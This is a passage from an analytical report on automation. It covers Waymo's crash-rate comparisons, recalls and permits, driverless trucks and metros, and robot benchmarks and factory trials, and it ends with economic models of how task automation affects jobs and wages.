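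Trucks are further behind. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The observer did not drive, but a haulage firm saves nothing on wages if it still needs someone in the seat. Kodiak has run trucks with nobody aboard since around the start of 2025, carrying sand on private roads in west Texas oilfields. Mining companies in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks since 2008, on roads closed to the public.

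Driverless trucks on motorways don't have to deal with pedestrians or junctions, but a loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs well over 100 metres to stop. Its sensors must therefore recognise hazards much further ahead than a city taxi's must, and stopping in the lane is not a safe fallback. In 2016, AI researchers gave even odds that AI would reach a truck-driving milestone by 2027. Running chosen routes in Texas is still well short of that milestone.

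### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo's crash rate is easy to calculate from its crashes and miles, but estimating how often people would have crashed on the same streets is much harder. The method on Waymo's safety page starts with police-recorded crashes involving human drivers in the same cities. It leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since a mile in central San Francisco carries more risk than one in a quiet suburb.

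Reporting rules also differ. Robotaxi operators must report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, whereas people often settle small crashes without calling the police. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, but it doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. The company says that no estimate of under-reporting exists for airbag crashes, and that human crashes probably still go unreported more often than its own. If so, the unadjusted human rates are somewhat too low.

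The results cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. They count only crashes in which the Waymo car itself hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
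| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. A count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate for injury crashes would be 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The choice of city affects the result more. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco, which gives a 90% reduction, and 2.49 in Los Angeles, which gives 65%. Anyone who doubts the San Francisco benchmark could use the Los Angeles result as a cautious estimate, which would still be a large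 improvement.

All of that is Waymo's own analysis, though it uses public reports that others can check. The peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%). The reductions in injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians were also statistically significant.

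Two other kinds of evidence depend less on the company's choices. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% less frequent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

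One objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. The insurance study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. That comparison accounts for the old cars but not for the drunk drivers. The fairest comparison for judging replacement would be with sober professional drivers, whose crash rate is probably lower than average.

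Comparisons based on injuries are weakened by the fact that some driverless cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang examined crash reports from all American operators for 2021 to 2024 and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with passengers and 66% of those between human drivers. He calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists do not depend on who is in the car, and Waymo's reductions for those are 93% and 86%.

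Jang also compares how often driverless cars strike other vehicles and are struck by them in rear-end collisions. In every such collision between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group do both equally often. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck (a ratio of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23). They could be partly responsible for being struck if they brake abruptly. Jang looked for a sign of this and reports none, but his check was whether the driverless cars were unusually often stationary when hit, and a car that brakes too hard may still be moving. In his rear-end crashes, 48% of the driverless cars were moving, compared with 35% of human-driven ones, so abrupt braking remains a possible cause. Waymo's own figures are consistent with abrupt braking contributing or not, because rear-end injury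 crashes fell by only 48%, the smallest reduction of any crash type it lists.

Finally, analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. This is true. The results are good evidence that Waymo's software drives more safely than people, but only on the city streets where Waymo has chosen to operate. The capability date has passed for those streets. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had most of its trouble in 2026.

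### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are too rare to measure over a few million miles. Suppose human drivers cause $\lambda$ deaths per mile and a driverless fleet has driven $n$ miles without one. If the fleet were only as safe as people, the probability of seeing no deaths would be $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, that probability has to fall to 5%, which requires

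$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda}$$

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars would need more than a decade to drive that far. Waymo's fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, given the rate of over 4 million miles a week quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

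But the formula assumes no deaths at all, and at least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Neither crash looks like the software's fault, but the human death rate also includes blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to count both. With two deaths the condition becomes

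$$e^{-\lambda n}\left(1 + \lambda n + \frac{(\lambda n)^2}{2}\right) = 0.05$$

and $n$ rises to about 578 million miles. Waymo would get there in the second half of 2027 at its recent pace, and each further death would add about 130 million miles. The national death rate also includes fast rural roads, on which Waymo does not drive. The rate for city streets is probably lower, so the real requirement is probably higher.

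No other Western operator has driven nearly as far. For now, the evidence that driverless cars save lives is the large fall in serious injuries, which usually happen in the same kinds of crash as deaths. This inference is reasonable, but a fleet could in principle avoid ordinary crashes and still occasionally have a catastrophic one of a kind that human drivers rarely have.

### Incidents, recalls and permits

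Waymo's worst known failures in 2025 and 2026 hardly show up in the crash rates, because few of them hurt anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and that the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. This kind of recall is a formal notice of a defect, which the company fixes with a software update. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the update.

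In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept away, and crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Recall alert*, 2026). The software had detected the water and slowed the car, but then kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where they could go in heavy rain while its engineers worked on a permanent repair. The restriction changed the operating domain but did not improve the driving.

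Construction zones were harder still. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began carrying passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars entered closed work zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another closed work zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that the company suspended freeway rides in every other market too.

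In all of these cases, a person would have understood the situation from a few cues, such as flashing lights, a line of cones or the behaviour of other drivers. In two of them, the first fix did not work. Similar problems will probably keep appearing as the cars reach new places, and each one can take months to solve. Once a fix works, every car in the fleet has it, whereas each new human driver has to learn about school buses individually.

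The freeway ban also shows how much the pace of deployment depends on permits. In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles, while states decide whether driverless cars may use the roads. California requires one permit from the DMV to operate and another from the CPUC to charge passengers. New York State still had no rules for fully driverless service in early 2026, so Waymo could test there only with a person at the wheel. Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, and Britain passed its own law in 2024. Waymo plans to start in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

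A regulator can also end a service. In October 2023 a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, then the second-largest American operator, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, partly because it had not been open about what happened, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Cost per mile

Waymo does not publish its cost per mile. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within its Other Bets division, which took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). That loss includes other businesses, research and expansion into new cities, so dividing it by Waymo's miles would tell us little about the cost of a ride.

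Some of the costs of driverless operation can be estimated. Waymo says the hardware for its latest system costs less than $20,000 a vehicle. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* repeats this figure but warns that it comes from the company. Californian cars average about 170 miles a day, so over five years the equipment would cost about 6.5 cents a mile. Remote assistance, at ten minutes a stop and $30 an hour, would add about 2.5 cents. A human driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile.

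The saving on the driver could therefore be very large, but Waymo must also pay for the car, charging, cleaning, depots, insurance and software engineers. Nearly half of its Californian miles are empty, so it drives 1.9 miles for each mile a passenger pays for, and all of these costs rise accordingly. Human drivers who own their cars bear many of these costs themselves. Sacra's estimate of Waymo's revenue in February 2026 works out at about $17 a ride, or roughly $4 a mile with a passenger aboard. At that price the service competes with human drivers more on comfort and novelty than on cost. Fares would have to fall a lot before driverless cars could take most of the market.

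### Driverless metros, and a range for 2030

Driverless trains are much older than robotaxis. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro line in 1983. Automating a metro train is far easier than automating a car, because the train doesn't steer and runs behind fences or in tunnels, away from other traffic. Yet by 2018 fully automated lines made up only about 7% of the length of the world's metros. Cities mostly automated new lines, because converting an old one means replacing its signals and often fitting platform doors while the line stays open, as well as reaching agreement with the drivers' unions. Paris converted its Line 1 between 2011 and 2012, nearly 30 years after the Lille line opened.

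Driverless cars should spread faster than that, since they need no new track and a taxi lasts years rather than decades. How much faster depends mainly on whether Waymo's growth keeps slowing. The table starts from a 1% share of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2026. It assumes that the whole market grows by 5% a year and that each car gives about 24 rides a day, as in California in September.

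| Growth in driverless rides per year | Share at the end of 2030 | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, a little slower than California in the past year | 3% | 13,000 |
| 70% | 7% | 29,000 |
| 110%, a little slower than Waymo in 2025 | 16% | 67,000 |

Car factories could easily supply any of these fleets. Reaching the 20% share that the median LEAP expert expected would take growth of about 120% a year, which means repeating Waymo's 2025 growth four times in a row. The events of 2026 make the outcomes in the first two rows more likely than the one in the third, although a successful launch by Tesla, which already builds cars in large numbers, could change that. A national suspension after a fatal crash could leave the share below all three.

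If the driverless share then grew by 25% a year, it would reach half of American ride-hailing in 2036 on the fastest path, around the end of 2039 on the middle path and in 2043 on the slowest. These dates are for taxis in the areas operators choose to serve. Even the 67,000 cars in the last row would drive only about 0.14% of all American road miles. Automating most of the rest would depend on driverless trucks and on driverless cars that people buy for themselves.

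## Robots in physical work: laboratory tests and factory trials

Driving is unusual among physical jobs because a car should touch nothing but the road. Cooks, cleaners, nurses and fitters spend all day handling objects that can slip, bend or break. Robots are much worse at handling objects than AI systems are at most desk work, and there are several reasons to expect the gap to last.

### Why physical work may come later

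In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that people don't notice how difficult perception and movement are because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robot AI company Physical Intelligence, gives the current example of language models that solve maths olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write the answer down with a pencil. The paradox can't be used to predict when machines will master physical skills, though. Recognising objects in photographs was once hard for computers too, and software now does it well.

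One practical obstacle is a lack of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had recorded robots' movements on that scale. Companies have to create the recordings themselves, as Physical Intelligence's researchers point out in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Usually a person steers the robot through a task many times, which is called teleoperation, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. Teaching a robot to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 chores would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work, which a large company could easily afford. But a different sock, table or lamp may require new recordings.

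Hardware is also expensive. *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech article on car plants from Centrum.cz, cites an estimate of 2.2 to 4.9 million crowns for one humanoid system, or roughly $100,000 to $230,000. A $100,000 robot that worked 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years would cost $3.33 an hour. At a quarter of human speed, it would cost about $13 to do the work a person does in an hour. Understanding AI reports that the purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying a robot, which would raise the total above $27, more than many American warehouse workers earn in an hour. Better software could make the robot faster and easier to install, but it would still have to be strong enough to lift real loads. For that reason, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks hardware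 prices might fall about fourfold at most (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

A robot's mistakes are also more harmful and harder to undo than a chatbot's. A user can delete a bad paragraph, but a robot can break a glass by dropping it or injure someone by falling on them.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Most attempts to make robots more adaptable now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model. At each step the model receives the current camera images $I_t$, the positions of the robot's joints $q_t$ and an instruction $\ell$, such as "put the cup in the sink". It returns a short series of target positions for the motors:

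$$(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k}) = \pi(I_t, q_t, \ell)$$

Developers first train one part of the model, a network, on images and text from the web, so it can tell a cup from a bowl. Another part, trained on recorded demonstrations, turns that network's output into movement. In the *RoboColosseum* set-up for a Franka research arm (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gets three camera views, and each action $a$ is a list of eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. The motors move, the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats.

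A small error can put the arm in a position that appears in none of the demonstrations, and the next movement is then more likely to be wrong. The risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 14-step task succeeds $0.95^{14}$ of the time, or 49%. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) gives results for one robot-control system in a simulated kitchen. The system succeeded in 48% of attempts at single actions, such as opening a drawer, but in under 10% of attempts at tasks that combine several actions. It failed in all 30 attempts to fetch toasted bread.

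Robots also perform poorly on new tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports simulated tests of π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model. After training on a set of tasks, it took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87% of the time, but never put a ring on a peg. On tasks outside the training set, its success rate averaged 24%.

### Tests in homes and on household tasks

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual collection of AI statistics, as reporting that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. The paper doesn't describe the robots or the tasks. Many household benchmarks run in simulation, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how robots would perform in a real home.

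RoboColosseum is more informative because it used physical robots outside the laboratory. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators tested five VLA models and three general AI agents in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories. In each of 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, they gave two unnamed systems the same robot, objects and instruction. The general agents did about as well as the VLA models, but no system completed tasks reliably.

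Nguyen and colleagues also gave the VLA models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. Even so, no model completed any of the five tasks set for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. On average the models got 13% to 23% of the way through. Their rankings also changed a lot between robots, so a good result on one robot is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

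Companies report much better results on tasks they have chosen. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judge laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use, partly because Physical Intelligence's models have done both in homes that were not in their training data. In *Startups to Join*, the newsletter writer rayansmalik says one of the company's earlier models succeeded about 80% of the time in such homes. This is consistent with the 24% for π0.5, because a familiar chore in a new home is easier than a new chore.

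The best-known household challenge is the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. The tasks include peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within four months Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them, much sooner than Holson expected. But the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, with tasks such as making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them.

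In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. That puts them in the middle term at the earliest. He still regards reliability and safety as the main obstacles, since a different table or different lighting can make a robot fail at a task it had done well.

Success rates also leave out human help. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence said its model had run a laundry robot, built by the start-up Weave, autonomously 92% of the time at a commercial cleaner's, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person controlled the robot the rest of the time, that would be about five minutes an hour, so one helper could look after at most 12 robots. Waymo's remote assistants, who only advise, each cover far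 more cars than that. In December 2025 a Weave robot at an industry summit spent several minutes on a single T-shirt without finishing it, according to 田's *人形機器人沒未來？*, a Taiwanese digest of American press coverage. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey had forecast a 50% chance that AI would be able to fold laundry by 2022.

The same digest describes a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X that relies on staff to steer it remotely so it can learn new chores. Buyers may be moving some of their housework to a remote worker instead of automating it.

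### Robots in factories and warehouses

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. By comparison, China alone has over two million conventional industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms, HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* reports. Shipments overstate the number of humanoids at work, because laboratories and entertainers buy them too. IDC put total sales at $740 million, or about $30,000 a robot. That is far below the estimate for an industrial system, which suggests many of these machines were small or basic.

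Carmakers' plans for humanoid robots differ widely in scale. BYD, a Chinese carmaker, intends to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, 2026). Renault wants ten by the end of the year and 350 a year later.

Humanoids in factories mostly load, unload, carry and sort. At the bearing maker ZhaoFeng, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids handled 60,000 parts in a year with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A skilled worker who takes 15 seconds a part could load 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks. At the robots' speed, a 2% failure rate means someone has to deal with about two failures an hour for each machine.

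Aitu makes a robot that places fabric for sewing machines. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (July 2026) reported the company's claims of 97% success in separating pieces of one fabric and a payback time of about 18 months. A month earlier, however, Aitu's chief executive had told 潮新闻 that the robot worked at 20–30% of human efficiency. These figures could both be true if the robot runs day and night, since 24 hours at a quarter of human speed equals six hours of a person's work.

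| Robot and task | Speed | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan arm, picking and stowing stock | Close to a person's | Rivière and Denain's review |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | Apparently faster than a person | Rivière and Denain's review |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting parcels | About a quarter of a person's | Rivière and Denain, from a one-hour company video |
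| Galbot's robot, picking boxes of medicine | About 40 seconds an item; no human figure | Understanding AI's reporter, on site |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | About 50 seconds a part; no human figure | Totals for the trial, given by Centrum.cz |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds, against about 15 for a person | Factory trial, reported by City News Service |
| Aitu's robot, handling fabric | 20–30% of human efficiency | Aitu's chief executive |
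| PIABOT's G2, threading holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best, against about 18 for a person | Factory trial, reported by Xinhua |

The two robots that did best in outside assessments, Vulcan and Stretch, are not humanoids. Vulcan is a fixed arm in an area closed to people, and an employee has to move Stretch to the container it will unload. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time. The G2's result is impressive, but it comes from one narrow operation. Xinhua also reports a trial in which a G2 did 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Even if the company counted correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 760.

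Few of these figures include the hours people spent setting up the robots, supervising them or stepping in when they failed. A reporter from the Chinese news outlet 潮新闻 found that engineers at the carmaker Zeekr had taken their humanoid robots back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers repeatedly turned down requests for a visit, most often saying that their robots were also back in the laboratory for adjustment.

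Legs also limit how long humanoids can work and create a risk of falls. According to Understanding AI, Unitree's G1 can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down. Agility Robotics has hundreds of its Digit humanoids with customers, according to Digital Trends' *before you buy into robot butlers hear what humanoid builders admit*, and keeps them in enclosures away from workers. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so a fall that is harmless in a small humanoid can be dangerous in a human-sized one. Wheeled robots avoid much of this risk but can't climb stairs.

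### Will more data be enough?

Some roboticists expect robots to become capable the way language models did, once companies have enough data and computing power. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called the problem "a few-years-away" one, according to Scientific American. Rivière and Denain cite a large comparison by the Toyota Research Institute in which a model with broad prior training matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist claimed that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration. If outside tests confirm this, collecting data will be a much smaller obstacle. The general AI agents' performance in RoboColosseum also suggests that progress on language models partly carries over to robots.

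Brooks disagrees. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, written in September 2025, he argues that speech recognition, image recognition and language models all succeeded because engineers first found good ways to record and represent the input. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal people need to understand speech. Nobody has done the same for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and videos of people working record none of what they feel. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

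His most vivid evidence is an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, but still lights it. This shows how much she relies on touch. A reader commenting on the essay objects that she learned the task with touch and then lost it, whereas a robot could learn from the start to use other signals.

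The results of Holson's challenge also count against Brooks's argument. Holson chose some tasks because he thought they required force sensing or hands with many fingers, but Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and simple pincers. In Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson admits he was wrong. So robots can sometimes do such tasks with vision alone. It is still unclear whether they can do them quickly and almost every time, as a factory requires.

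Adding touch to robots is hard. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none of the sensors stand up to heavy use, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a task to the model by where the robot makes contact with an object instead of in words, and reports better results than π0.5 in new settings. This supports Brooks's point that the choice of data matters, but not his claim that robots need a human-like sense of touch.

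The most direct test would be to train the same model on the same demonstrations with and without touch sensors, then repeat the comparison with ten times as much data. The case for scaling would be much stronger if the performance gap closed, but if it remained, especially on tasks such as finding a key by feel in a bag, that would suggest Brooks is right. RoboColosseum could provide another test if Nguyen and colleagues repeat it each year with the same cameras and grippers. A rise in scores to 90% or more on tasks without site-specific training would be hard to explain if vision were the limit. Low scores alone would be inconclusive, because they could equally result from too little data.

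Brooks's date is easier to check. It would be wrong if, before September 2035, a company showed that humanoids doing varied work with their hands cost less than the people they replaced, even after counting installation, repairs and remote help. Shipment figures don't measure that, and according to Centrum.cz nobody has yet published evidence that humanoids on a production line save as much as they cost.

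## Economic theory: when automating tasks removes jobs

A humanoid robot won't replace a worker if it costs more than the worker does. If a machine becomes cheaper, employment in that job can fall, but it can also rise because lower prices attract more customers. Economists can use models to predict which will happen under given conditions, but not when those conditions will arise.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

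Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either workers or machines. Automation moves a task from workers to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. They call this the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so people buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which creates more work in the tasks people still do. When the saving is small, little of this new work is created. For example, a self-checkout till that costs only slightly less than a cashier removes the cashier's work without making groceries noticeably cheaper.

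New tasks can also appear, as web design did with the internet. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the demand for labour. They attribute slow US employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

New kinds of work have historically arrived slowly. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, a gain of less than half a percentage point a year. If AI took over tasks much faster than that, new work arriving at the old pace would not make up for the work lost. The model also assumes that people have the advantage in new tasks, but a sufficiently general AI system could remove that advantage.

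### How demand decides the number of jobs

In the simplest case, machines save a fraction $a$ of the time on a share $s$ of the work. The labour needed for each unit of output falls to $1 - sa$ of its old level. If customers get the whole saving, the price falls in the same proportion. How much more they then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, $e$, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases when the price falls by 1%. Purchases become $(1 - sa)^{-e}$ times their old level, so the total demand for labour becomes

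$$L = (1 - sa)(1 - sa)^{-e} = (1 - sa)^{1-e}$$

Suppose drafting takes 40% of a translator's time and a machine halves the drafting time, so that $s = 0.4$ and $a = 0.5$. Each page then takes 20% less time. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients order more pages, but demand for translators' time still falls by 11%. With an elasticity of 1.5 it rises by 12%, and with an elasticity of 1 it doesn't change.

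This calculation assumes that pay per hour, the quality of the work and the elasticity all stay the same, and that labour is the only cost. Dropping the last assumption can reverse the result. If labour makes up only half of the price, a 20% saving in labour cuts the price by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by 17% and the demand for labour falls to 94% of its original level. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.1. This matters for radiology because a scan also requires an expensive machine and someone to operate it.

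The formula breaks down when machines do everything, because it makes the price zero. A better version includes the cost of the machines. Let $x$ be the share of the work that people still do, and let a machine cost a fraction $c$ of what a person would cost for the same work. The demand for labour is then

$$L = x\,[x + c(1-x)]^{-e}$$

When $x$ is zero, $L$ is zero at any elasticity, because machines do all the work even if customers buy ten times as much. The table shows how $L$ changes as $x$ falls towards zero if machines cost a tenth as much as people.

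| Share of the work done by machines | Labour, elasticity 0.5 | Labour, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 1.35 |
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, employment stays above its original level until machines do about 94% of the work, and then collapses. In practice, demand would probably level off earlier, because people eventually have all the scans or taxi rides they want, so employment would start falling sooner. Either way, rising employment in a job is weak evidence that the job will last.

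The economist Joshua Gans is more reassured by it. He compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, arguing that other workers should worry less because radiologists' jobs were the most clearly at risk and radiologists are thriving. He also cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. On the simple formula, automating that entire third would leave demand for their labour at 0.82 of its old level if the elasticity is 0.5, and at 1.22 if it is 1.5. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that better image-reading software alone would eliminate the profession. The canary argument is weaker, because radiologists still read nearly every image themselves, so Gans's test has barely begun.

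### When one weak link spoils the product

The calculation so far treats tasks as separate, but in many jobs one badly done task can ruin the rest. In January 1986 a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* and the whole vehicle was lost. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. As *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) sets it out, a firm's output $Z$ is the product of its workers' outputs:

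$$Z = Y_1 \times Y_2 \times \dots \times Y_n$$

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to tasks. If a worker does each of a job's five tasks at 90% of perfect quality, the result is worth 0.9⁵, or 59% of the maximum. If machines take over four of the tasks and do them at 99%, the result rises to 86%. Improving the fifth task also becomes more valuable, because raising its quality from 90% to 95% now adds 4.8 percentage points to the result instead of 3.3. The worker can also give that task her full attention. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation.

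When a machine can do the fifth task too, the employer no longer needs her. Her pay may therefore peak just before the job disappears. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, even if the technology improves smoothly. With driverless trucks, for example, most of the saving comes only when no part of the trip needs a person in the cab.

The O-ring model suits surgery or aviation better than work that comes in separate pieces, such as translating product manuals, where a mistake in one does not spoil the next. Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows how a senior job can survive because its tasks belong together, while the less expert job that used to supply the automated task disappears. For example, a law firm might keep its partners but stop hiring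 the juniors who searched through documents.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how these forces compete across the whole economy. Total labour income collapses near full automation if the set of tasks that need people shrinks faster than the value of work on each remaining task grows. If that set shrank by 10% a year while the value of work on each remaining task rose by 12%, labour income would grow slowly. This growth could last a long time, but only while some tasks still needed people.

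### Expert and routine tasks

Automation affects pay partly by changing how many people can do what remains of a job. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but few people can do the controller's job. In the United States, the median guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380, according to *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024).

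Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, tested this on American occupations. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the tasks that needed little expertise. When it removed the expert tasks instead, wages fell and employment rose, because more people could do the job. The data cover more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018, MIT Sloan reports. Thompson's example there is the taxi driver, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Pay fell and the number of drivers grew. But in the same years, ride-hailing apps also made it much easier to start driving for money, so navigation was probably only part of the cause.

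Displacement can therefore take the form of lower pay in a growing occupation. For translators, the effect depends on the work left once a machine has written the draft. Checking a contract for a mistake that would change its meaning takes at least as much expertise as translating it, but tidying up a hotel description takes less, so more people can compete for that work. Merali's finding that AI speeds up less skilled translators most suggests that the remaining work often requires less expertise, although his experiment did not measure market wages.

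### What exposure scores measure

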